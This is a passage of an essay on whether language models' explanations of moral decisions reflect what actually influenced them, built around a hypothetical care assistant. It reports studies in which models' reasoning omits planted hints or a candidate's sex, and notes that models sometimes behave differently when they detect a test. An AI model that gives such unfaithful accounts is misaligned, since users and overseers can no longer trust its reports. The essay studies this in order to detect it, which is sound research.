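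In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to the questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

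A model's explanations can leave out what influenced its answer even when no one has planted a hint. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

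Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure by giving each fact in a question two scores. The first is how far the model's answers shift, on average, when only that fact changes. The second is how often the model's explanations present the fact as an influence. The more closely the two scores correlate across the facts, the more faithful the explanations are. In their tests on questions about social bias, some explanations omitted the influence of bias, and others omitted the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had mattered.

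### Can people predict a model from its explanations?

Newer models are misled by planted hints less often, so tests that rely on such hints reveal less each year. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, as a faithful explanation should.

They showed a second model (the predictor) a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. The predictor guessed how the first model would answer the new question, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

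(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%. The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37% on this measure, so their explanations helped the predictors anticipate their behavior.

Much of that information could have come from another model, though. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score for the leading GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The other families lost between 1.7 and 3 points. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that an outsider's don't, but an unrelated model that gives the same answer can write explanations that are nearly as useful for prediction.

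The results were worst for moral decisions. Averaged over all the models, explanations produced 42.8% of the possible improvement in predictions on questions about diabetes, but only 6.0% on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill. If someone would have mispredicted a model 30 times in 100 without explanations, a score of 6% means that explanations would prevent about two of those mistakes. For all four Gemma 3 models, explanations of the car dilemmas made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues warn that the sets of questions differ in many ways, including difficulty, so morality itself may not be the cause. But they note that Matton and colleagues found models' explanations less faithful on ethical questions.

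In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The principle sounds impartial, but anyone relying on it would have predicted the second decision wrongly. Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per question, so some reversals could be due to chance. However, their repeated runs of two other models suggest that randomness accounts for less than half of the unfaithfulness.

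If the assistant had a similar fault, it might tell daughters about missed medicine but not sons. It might cite the danger in its letters to daughters and the promise in its letters to sons, so that each letter would look fine by itself.

### Do models cite the reasons that people cite?

Comparing a model's reasons with people's reasons does not show whether the model acted on the reasons it gave. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 500 short moral questions to human annotators and seven models. The leading commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) gave the same verdict as the human majority on 88–89% of the questions.

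For some questions, annotators and models also chose the principles behind their verdict from a list of ten based on Ross's duties. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. If an annotator chooses harm and promise-keeping and a model chooses harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

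| Who is compared | Everyday wrongdoing | Duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Annotators with each other | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Leading commercial models with each other | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A model's reasons overlapped with a person's by 0.35, almost as much as two annotators' reasons overlapped with each other (0.42). Both figures are low compared with the 88% agreement on verdicts. Many cases involve several wrongs at once, and people pick different ones to mention. The models' similarity to each other is more striking. If the company asks a second model to review the first one's letter to the man, the second model's approval may show little more than that the two tend to produce similar reasons.

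The models also differed from the annotators in which principles they favoured. In the questions about duties and excuses, annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other principle (26.9% of mentions), whereas models cited it much less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. One question asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver's excuse is "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong, which is a judgement about the theft and doesn't address whether the theft excuses the driver from paying.

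A model with these habits might tell the man that it had weighed his dignity against his safety and never mention the promise, even though the promise is what he would complain about. Its decision could still have depended on the promise. Machidon and colleagues compared only the reasons annotators and models gave, and they say that these reasons needn't have caused the verdicts. The human data are also limited, with three annotators per question from a pool of five people of broadly Central European background.

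### Grading the quality of moral reasoning

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have learned the language of moral maturity and little else. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development to grade more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six familiar dilemmas. The lowest stage is about avoiding punishment, the fourth is about law and social order, and the top two appeal to social contracts and universal principles. According to the figures the researchers use, about half of human adults reason mainly at Stage 4 and roughly a fifth above it. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, and neither model size nor prompt wording made much difference.

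Some models also gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers classed as lower-stage. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest mismatches. Kasat and colleagues call such mismatches "moral decoupling" and the broader tendency "moral ventriloquism".

The result about language is believable, but it may reflect the scale as much as the models. Developers train models to talk about rights and dignity, which is how Kohlberg's top stages describe people talking. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They also used language models as graders, which may give higher grades to the same phrases, and didn't check the grades against human ones. The paper's figures for how far the models diverge from people are inconsistent. They range from 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and are above 0.60 for every model in another. The contrast between 86% and a fifth doesn't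 depend on those figures.

The evidence that models' moral explanations are decoupled from their choices is weaker than it sounds. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg graded how people argued. People at almost any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it, so it is hard to say what makes a choice lower-stage. The mismatch would be clear if a model argued for stealing the drug and then recommended leaving it. Two Stage 5 answers can also depend on completely different facts, so steady stage scores across dilemmas are weak evidence for Kasat and colleagues' view that models ignore the details of each problem.

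Other researchers ask human experts to set the standard. *MoReBench* (2025) tests models' written reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports that the benchmark's 23,018 marking criteria come from experts in moral philosophy, and that its results suggest larger models are not reliably better at moral reasoning and models favour particular ethical theories. Such a benchmark could show the care company whether the assistant tends to notice the promise, the danger and the missing information, but not whether any of them affected the reply, because a model could get full marks for an analysis it didn't use.

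Wu and colleagues address that question more directly. They gave models 3,302 dilemmas that grow more serious over five stages, which tests what models do when the facts change as well as what they write. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, the strength of the models' preferences shifted as the stakes rose, but the order of their values largely held.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for moral concepts in a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They use a *probe*, a simple formula, to test whether some piece of information can be read from the activations. In *steering*, they add numbers to the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes. Probing can show that information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as steering.

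Huang and colleagues had models reason about moral questions in four steps. A separate model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical theories, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55–58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in fewer than a fifth of the answers. However, the leading theory typically got only about 35 points, so a small difference in scoring could count as a change.

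An earlier experiment with six OpenAI models varied whether a model reasoned in steps and whether it had to stick to one moral theory. Models that reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory matched the expected verdict 60.8% of the time, compared with 53–54% in the other three conditions. This gives some support to the idea that ordinary moral verdicts don't follow from a single theory. However, combining whole theories is different from weighing a promise against a danger, and a utilitarian and a Kantian could each take account of both the promise and the danger.

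The probes could partly recover the mix of theories from the activations of two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Their predictions were 17–22% closer to the scores than guesses based only on the step number. But Huang and colleagues took the activations at the end of each step, so the probes may have been detecting what the model had just written. After a model writes a sentence about duty, its activations would probably carry traces of "duty" even if duty played no part in its decision.

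Their steering experiment tested for an effect on behaviour, and the results were inconsistent. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory. Steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen and eliminated it in Llama. The researchers ran only the steered models in compressed form, so compression may account for some of the change.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence that moral concepts affect what models do. The researchers used a psychological theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They calculated a direction in a model's activations for each concern by averaging the activations on short stories about violations of it and subtracting the average for other stories. When they shifted the activations of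 14 models along these directions, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire moved steadily towards the chosen concern in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

Yu and colleagues take the five directions as support for pluralism about morality. But they searched for five, and a search for three or ten might also have succeeded. Some of the directions also did little better than chance at identifying real online posts about the moral concern each was meant to represent. The experiment does show that a model can contain distinct moral concepts that influence its answers. The five-part letter is true only if at least two such concepts influenced the same decision. Yu and colleagues didn't test decisions in dilemmas, or whether the models' written explanations mention the concepts that influenced their answers.

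Researchers could apply the same method to the care case by finding a direction for promises, suppressing it while the assistant decides whether to tell the daughter, and checking whether the assistant discloses more readily. If it does, and its letter never mentions a promise, the letter omits something that influenced the decision. This test requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a developer may not have.

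### People rationalise too

A defender of the assistant could say that people are no better at knowing why they make moral judgments. In a 2000 experiment, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most students condemned them. An interviewer then rebutted each reason the students gave, for example by pointing out that there could be no baby. Many stuck to their verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it, which Haidt and his colleagues called *moral dumbfounding*.

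Royzman, Kim and Leeman objected in 2015 that many participants either don't believe the story's claim that nobody is harmed or think incest is wrong in itself. Those participants have a reason for their judgment, even if the interviewer rejects it. When the researchers excluded them, little or no dumbfounding remained. McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that a person's judgment is based on it. They looked for participants who also brought up the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. Few participants met both conditions, and dumbfounding reappeared.

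In the experiment with switched photographs, people defended a choice of face they had never made. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg found a similar effect with moral opinions in 2012. They asked people to rate moral statements on a paper survey, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two of them. When participants read their answers back, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. But when Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, most people noticed the switch if an interviewer had first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen.

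People sometimes invent their reasons, sometimes have reasons that experimenters dismiss, and can explain themselves better when questioned carefully. A false letter is still unacceptable, though. The students who admitted that they couldn't explain their verdict at least told their listener the truth, and language models seem less likely to make such an admission. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models chose between short profiles to answer factual questions, such as which film's director died later. Without prompting, the models rejected a profile for lacking a particular fact in 20.8% of cases. When asked what was missing, they named something in 72.5% of cases, but their choices were no more accurate. About 32% of these complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact.

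The dispute about dumbfounding also suggests how to check an explanation. McHugh and colleagues asked whether people applied their stated reason when the case changed. An engineer can test the assistant in the same way, with far more cases than a human participant would complete.

### A test for the assistant

Suppose a new version of the company's assistant is based on a language model. It tells the daughter about the missed doses and later writes to the man: "I told her because you had gone three days without your heart medicine and she could reach you tonight. I had promised to keep your health private, but the danger mattered more. If you had missed a vitamin, or if a nurse had been on her way, I would have kept quiet." The company could test this letter as follows.

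1. Write down what the letter implies about other cases before running any of them, so that nobody can reinterpret it afterwards.
2. Run the original case many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same text.
3. Change each fact that the letter cites, one at a time, and see whether the decision changes as the letter implies.
4. Change facts that the letter doesn't cite, and see whether the decision stays the same.
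5. Add an irrelevant fact, to see how much any change to the record disturbs the assistant.

The results might look like this. (The figures are invented.)

| Change to the case | What the letter implies | Times it told her, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tell her | 96 |
| The heart medicine becomes a vitamin | Keep quiet | 7 |
| A nurse is on her way | Keep quiet | 12 |
| The daughter lives two hundred miles away | Tell her less often | 95 |
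| A son writes instead of a daughter | Tell him | 97 |
| Her message no longer contains "I'm worried sick" | Tell her | 55 |
| The record adds that he has new curtains | Tell her | 94 |

The letter is right about the vitamin and the nurse but wrong that her being able to reach him mattered, since distance made no difference. It also leaves out her wording, even though removing that wording nearly halved the disclosures. The differences between 94, 95, 96 and 97 are small enough to be chance. The company should correct the letter and consider whether it wants an assistant that gives more information to people who sound frightened.

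Rastogi's experiment shows why the fifth step matters. When a model had rejected a candidate for lacking a fact, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In the first group of three models, this moved the choice towards that candidate more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The effect wasn't clear in a second group of models, or when the first group had six candidates to choose from instead of four. In the six-candidate version, an irrelevant sentence also had more effect when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had named than to one it hadn't mentioned. Without that comparison, some of the effect of simply adding text would have looked like evidence for the stated reason. These were small models answering factual questions, so the lesson is more about method than about moral decisions.

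The same approach works for claims about missing information. If the letter says the assistant didn't know whether the man's cardiologist had stopped the drug, an engineer can run the case again with a note that the cardiologist stopped it on Monday. For comparison, the engineer can do another run with a note that the cardiologist moved the man's appointment to Monday.

### Testing a reason that lost

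The letter gives the promise as a reason against telling the daughter, so removing it should make the assistant more likely to tell her. But the assistant already tells her in 96 runs out of 100, which leaves almost no room for an increase, so the company should test the promise in a case where the decision is closer. If the man has missed only two days, for example, the assistant might tell her in 35 runs out of 100 with the promise and in 70 without it. That would be good evidence that the promise counted, even though other reasons outweighed it on the third day.

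Some measures of faithfulness would get this wrong. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Its method adds the word "secretly" and checks whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the secrecy. The explanation counts as faithful if the two results match. This is a sensible way to catch a hidden influence such as "worried sick", but it would mark the letter as unfaithful for mentioning the promise on the third day, because the promise didn't change the result. A company that trained its assistant on this measure could teach it to leave out the reasons that were outweighed, which are the ones the man most needs to hear about. Matton and colleagues' measure is safer here because it detects changes in how likely each answer is, even when the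 usual answer stays the same.

A company can also ask the model what edit to the case would have changed its answer, and then test that edit. The assistant might say, "I would have kept quiet if a nurse had been on her way." *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks whether the edits that models propose do change their answers, how small those edits are, and whether they involve the evidence that people consider relevant. The smallest edit that changes the answer is the most informative, since almost any answer would change if the engineer rewrote the whole record.

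### What a pass would mean

If the company corrects the assistant and the next letter passes every test, the company knows that the decision depended on the facts in the letter, but not yet whether they mattered for the reason given. The assistant might keep quiet about vitamins because it recognises that missing one is harmless, or because the word "vitamin" rarely appears near emergencies in its training data. To find out which, an engineer could replace the heart medicine with insulin, with a blood thinner, and with an invented drug that the record describes as dangerous to miss. "The danger to you" fairly describes the basis for the assistant's decision if it treats all of these like the heart medicine, but not if it reacts only to familiar names.

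Changing one fact at a time can also make a faithful letter look unfaithful. If either of two facts would be enough for the decision, as with the missed heart medicine and the chest pain, removing one leaves the decision the same, so an engineer also has to test removing both. Ten facts already make 45 pairs, and nobody can list every uncited fact that might matter. Matton and colleagues have a second model list the facts in each question, which helps identify those in the record. The company should add other influences it already suspects, such as the sex of the person asking, the tone of their message and the order of the facts.

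The edited cases also have to make sense. If an engineer changes the heart medicine to a vitamin but leaves in a cardiologist's note saying how important it is to take it, the assistant may react to the contradiction. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing real cases that differ in one or two respects. A company with thousands of clients could do the same with its own records, as long as it respects the clients' privacy.

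Models may also behave differently when a case looks like a test, and Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that their models had detected one. Realistic edits reduce that risk but don't remove it. A result also applies only to the version that the company tested, so a letter that was accurate when it was sent may no longer be accurate after the developer updates the model.

For these reasons, the company would do better to write the letter from the test results than to ask the model for one and check it afterwards. A letter based on the table would tell the man: "We reran that evening with different facts. The assistant would almost always have kept quiet if it had been about a vitamin, or if a nurse had been coming. It was also much more likely to tell your daughter because she sounded frightened. We don't think that should count, and we are changing it."

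## What if a sound decision cannot be explained in commonsense terms?

Even a letter based on careful tests helps the man only if it gives him reasons he can recognise, and a decision might be right for reasons he can't recognise. Suppose the assistant also decides where the company's one evening nurse goes. The man has a 4% chance of a heart crisis tonight that a visit would prevent, and the nurse has promised to visit him. Twelve other clients live in a block of flats across town, each with a 0.5% chance of a preventable crisis. The nurse doesn't have time to visit both the man and the block. Twelve times 0.5% is 6%, which is more than the man's 4%, so the assistant sends her to the block.

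Many people would feel that she should have gone to the man, who was expecting her and was in the most danger. If the assistant was right, that feeling is mistaken, and explaining the decision in ordinary moral terms may make a good decision look bad.

### Why ordinary moral judgment might be the wrong standard

Commonsense morality has often been wrong. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, cites slavery as proof that most people, and the law, can be wrong about ethics. A program that followed majority opinion among Virginia's slaveholders would have helped to catch runaways, and its users would have found its explanations sensible. Moral opinion also varies. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, mentions Herodotus's story about the Persian king Darius, who tried to persuade different peoples to change their funeral customs. The Greeks, who burned their dead, wouldn't eat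 their fathers' bodies for any money, and the Callatiae, who ate theirs, begged him not to speak of burning them.

Singer's main argument is about judgments most people share. Most would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but wouldn't push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Philosophers have looked for a principle that explains the difference. One proposal is that pushing uses the stranger merely as a means. But most people would also divert the trolley onto a loop of track where a large man's body would stop it, and that uses him as a means too.

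The psychologist Joshua Greene looked for a cause instead. He and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was up close. The few who approved of pushing took longer to answer. Singer adds that for most of our history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we evolved a strong reaction against doing that and none against pulling levers. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, and concludes that we should push.

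Greene (2014) argues in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* that such findings favour some forms of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. In *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, Lott (2016) sets out the argument as follows.

1. Judgments typical of an ethics of rights and duties come mainly from automatic emotional reactions, while judgments that weigh up consequences come mainly from conscious reasoning.
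2. Automatic reactions work well only where trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or personal experience.
3. On unfamiliar problems, we should therefore rely less on automatic reactions and more on reasoning. A problem is probably unfamiliar if it comes from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the facts.
4. On those problems, then, we should distrust the reactions that support rights and duties.

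The decision about the nurse's route seems to meet both tests for being unfamiliar. Our ancestors had no experience with computers that assign nurses, and the man and the tenants' families could agree on every percentage and still disagree about where she should go. If Greene is right, the feeling that she should go to the man deserves little trust, and a letter that treats it as a reason misleads its readers.

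The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. Singer calls his paper a sketch and the brain scans preliminary. In 2009, McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and traced the difference to a small number of dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm. Peter Railton is more optimistic about intuitions because research suggests people may acquire them through sophisticated learning that draws on a lot of information, though Greene (2017) questions his optimism. Greene's test for unfamiliar problems is also too broad. People mostly ask for explanations when they disagree with a decision, so a large share of the decisions that need explaining would count as unfamiliar.

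It's also hard to debunk only the intuitions one dislikes. Evolution presumably explains why we think pain is bad, and a welfare program depends on that belief. Singer replies that evolution gave us no general concern for strangers, so the belief that five deaths are worse than one must have another source, perhaps reason. His reply may defend impartiality from debunking, but not the belief that pain is bad.

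Lott makes a more basic objection, using Greene's example of incest between consenting adults who take precautions against pregnancy. Greene suggests that if our urge to condemn them evolved to prevent birth defects, and we have no other reason to condemn them, we should stop. Lott answers that whether we should stop depends only on whether we have another good reason, not on how the urge evolved. Similarly, suppose people hide illness because our ancestors lost rank when they looked weak. The company still couldn't drop privacy from its list of reasons, because privacy also lets the man decide who runs his life.

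Lott's reply works less well for convictions that have no further grounds, such as Ross's belief that a promise creates a claim. If someone showed that we would feel certain of this whether or not it were true, Ross would have little left to appeal to.

### Familiar reasons against a familiar verdict

Even if many ordinary moral judgments are wrong, a company can still explain its decisions in ordinary terms, because it can use people's moral considerations without accepting the conclusions they usually draw from them. In Herodotus's story, the Greeks and the Callatiae could each see their custom as a way to honour their fathers. A Greek who explained a funeral pyre in those terms would have given the Callatiae a reason they recognised, even though they hated the idea of burning their dead.

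Opponents of slavery used familiar considerations to attack an equally familiar verdict. On 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, gave a speech in Rochester, New York. He pointed out that a black man in Virginia could be put to death for seventy-two crimes, and a white man for only two of them. He argued that by holding black men responsible for crimes, the state had already admitted that they were moral beings. His listeners also believed that a man owns his own body and that it's wrong to make people work without wages or to break up their families. Douglass showed them, without offering a new moral theory, that these beliefs already condemned slavery.

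A system that refused to return a runaway slave could have explained its decision in the same way. It would have given the man's claim to his own body as the deciding reason, and the slaveholder's property claim as a reason cancelled by the fact that nobody can own a person.

An explanation in familiar terms can give people good reasons to change their minds and still not persuade them. Slaveholders defended slavery by appealing to property, scripture and their supposed care for the people they enslaved, and it took a war to end slavery in the United States.

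An improvement is harder to explain when it requires people to *give up* a consideration. The man can understand that the nurse was more likely to prevent a crisis in the block. But if the assistant gave no weight to her promise, the company also has to tell him that promises don't count in themselves, which may not follow from anything he believes. The company could offer him only a theory about how his moral feelings evolved, whereas Douglass could show his listeners that they contradicted themselves.

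Sometimes nobody can name the reason for a decision. Suppose the assistant writes to some daughters and not to others, and nobody has found a rule that fits the pattern. A year later, a panel studies what happened and prefers the assistant's choices to those the nurses would have made. The panel has some evidence that the pattern is sound, but it can't tell a father why the assistant wrote to his daughter.

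### Deciding by one standard and explaining by another

The company might let the assistant decide by the best available standard and talk to clients about promises because clients understand them. Utilitarians have long considered something similar for people. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare didn't want people to use utilitarian reasoning for every decision, because they lack the time and information and tend to talk themselves into whatever suits them.

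Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls theories like Hare's *indirect*. Under an indirect theory, people should think in simpler terms, but nobody has to be ignorant of the theory itself. An *esoteric* theory implies that some people shouldn't believe it even though it is true.

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Sidgwick accepted that, on his theory, an act might be right if done in secret but wrong if done openly, because its rightness depends on its consequences and publicity changes them. He added that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret. He knew that ordinary people would reject it, and he thought there were good utilitarian reasons to let them, since concealment damages a person's habit of telling the truth and society can't discourage bad conduct that it never hears about. He also thought that cases in which one person may quietly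 break a generally useful rule must be rare. To explain how there could be any, he gave the example of a bridge that one traveller can cross safely but an army might break.

Suppose the assistant maximises expected welfare in every case but tells clients, "I keep my promises unless your life is in danger." The company estimates that if it published the real standard, 4,000 of its 40,000 clients would stop logging their medicines, and 20 of those would have a crisis as a result. If each crisis loses 1,000 points of welfare, publishing the standard would lose 20,000. Unless secrecy does more harm than that, the standard favours continuing to tell clients that the assistant keeps its promises, even though it doesn't treat them as binding.

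Sidgwick's cautions count heavily against this plan. One person who quietly breaks a rule may do no harm, but a program that does the same in 40,000 flats could do a lot. The company also can't rely on secrecy, because engineers can replay decisions, employees leave and clients compare letters. If the clients found out, they would have little reason to believe the assistant about anything else.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's doctrine "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides society into a few people who know the real standard and many whom they manage through other beliefs. A care company whose engineers know about the welfare scores and whose clients hear only about promises fits that description. John Rawls ruled out such arrangements in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with his *publicity condition*. People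 who choose principles of justice must assume that everyone will know them, so they can't choose one that works only if hidden. Rawls meant the condition for a society's basic institutions, so it applies more naturally to a national health service than to a small private firm.

Consequentialists can reply that such objections assume their theory is false. They judge the act of publishing a moral standard by its consequences, as they judge any other act. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, though Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality* notes that they accept strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances.

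Cholbi tries to find an objection that a consequentialist couldn't dismiss in this way. A moral theory imposes burdens on particular people. How heavy a burden is depends partly on how it feels to the person bearing it, which outsiders often can't tell. That person can be wrong, as Scrooge was when he found ordinary moral demands excessive, but nobody can show that the burden is justified without taking the person's view into account. So the justification can't be secret. Cholbi also thinks that the parts of a moral theory can't be justified separately, so he concludes that the whole theory must be open to scrutiny.

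When the company valued the man's distress at 25 points, it made the kind of judgment that Cholbi distrusts. The company could reply that it can survey clients about how much they mind exposure without telling them how it uses their answers. But it would then learn only how much exposure hurts them, not whether they could accept an arrangement that trades their privacy for welfare case by case. The step from assessing burdens to explaining the whole theory is more doubtful, since a client might judge the trade fairly without hearing every argument for utilitarianism. Even so, the company could still owe the man an explanation of the trade.

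### Simplifying without deceiving

The company can be honest without explaining everything. A cardiologist who calls the heart a pump leaves out most of what she knows, but her patient could read a textbook that evening and trust her as much as before. Deception works only until the listener finds out. So before sending a letter, the company can ask whether the man would still feel that the letter treated him fairly if he also read the program's full specification.

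The welfare program's explanation in terms of promises fails this test, because the man would learn from the specification that the program counted the promise to him only because breaking it would distress him.

An assistant on Hare's model can pass this test. Suppose the company concludes that clients do best when they can rely on confidentiality, so it adopts a rule that the assistant keeps health information private unless there is a serious danger to life. The assistant follows the rule even when a calculation favours telling. The promise then affects what the assistant does, and the company can openly add, "We keep promises because people need to be able to rely on us." Hooker (2016) reports in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* that De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves concede that people should make moral decisions by rules.

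Hare's reasons for using rules mostly concern human weaknesses, which a fast program may not share. The better reason for giving the assistant rules is that its clients need to predict what it will do. Following them means that on some evenings it will keep quiet when telling the daughter would have done more good. The company also has to publish the conditions under which its engineers may override the rule. The rule protects nobody if they can override it whenever a calculation favours doing so.

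Ordinary rules needn't govern every decision. Greene advises people to trust their intuitions in everyday life and reason explicitly about unfamiliar or controversial problems, especially large institutional ones. Freiman argues in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that even utilitarians have good reason to use intuition in their personal conduct. Following Greene's advice, the company could handle a client's secrets by ordinary rules and plan the nurse's route by explicit calculation. It would then have to publish its method for planning the route and stop the nurse from promising visits that might be cancelled under that method.

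### Should people accept a moral verdict they can't follow?

Suppose the company hides nothing but doesn't know why the assistant's verdict is right. It tells the nurse that the assistant has a good record and recommends writing to a client's daughter. The nurse would have kept quiet, and now has to decide whether to believe the assistant's verdict.

Alison Hills discusses a human version of this problem in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys meat but begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who says that it is, and Eleanor believes her. Eleanor may now *know* that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't *understand* why. Hills takes moral understanding to consist of abilities, including giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions for oneself. Eleanor can't explain what is wrong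 with eating meat, or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares this to knowing a physics formula without understanding why one step is addition rather than subtraction.

There may be further losses. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports that Hills and Sarah McGrath both think an act based on moral deference lacks moral worth. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) also considers whether trusting moral testimony damages a person's character. In practice, if the nurse has only the verdict, she can't write the man a truthful account of the reasons, and she won't know whether the verdict still applies when he moves in with his sister.

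*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is more valuable than bare knowledge but denies that this makes it bad to depend on reliable testimony. Eleanor gains no understanding by ignoring her friend, and she may go on doing something wrong. The people a decision affects have even less reason to want the decider to work everything out alone. If the nurse has quarrelled with the daughter and knows she can't judge the case fairly, she should ask a calmer colleague, and the father would want her to.

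In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa rejects Hills's account of understanding. She argues that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters. On Sliwa's view, a nurse who reliably sees what to do at a bedside understands it, even if she explains it badly. The same may not be true of an AI assistant with a good record, because it has no first-hand experience of things like illness or betrayal.

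All these arguments for deference depend on knowing that the adviser is reliable. Drivers can judge a mechanic by whether their cars start, but the reliability of a machine's moral verdicts is difficult to establish. Suppose the assistant agrees with a panel of nurses and patients in 95 cases out of 100. This shows that the assistant usually judges as they do, but not who is right about the other five cases. After hearing new arguments, the panel might adopt the assistant's view in four of those five. That would be some reason to take the assistant's verdict in the fifth seriously. But the four cases are weaker evidence about a verdict that nobody can explain, because in those cases the panel ended up with reasons it could understand. The panel might also have just deferred to the assistant, as people did in the experiments with chatbot advice.

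### Can a machine have moral authority?

Sparrow argues that reliability is the wrong thing to look for. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks most readers will find this shallow, though it wouldn't be shallow to use an app to work out mortgage interest or to let a trusted garage decide how to fix a car.

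According to Sparrow, the difference is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do the mortgage calculation for Adam, but the decision about his father is his, and so is any remorse that follows. Others can advise him, but how much their advice should count depends on who they are. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that *moral authority* comes from a person's life and character, and from how seriously they stand behind their words. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced a similar choice and banal when printed on a tea towel. Machines have no such lives and can't feel remorse, so a machine can advise Adam only as a book can, by offering information and ways to frame the problem.

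Sparrow's argument doesn't count against verdicts that are explained. He accepts that the value of theoretical advice doesn't depend on its source, and the same seems true of reasons that people can check. If the assistant points out that the man's daughter has moved two hundred miles away, the nurse can confirm this and see why it matters, whoever or whatever brought it up. She needs the assistant to have authority, which Sparrow thinks it lacks, only when it gives her a verdict without a usable reason.

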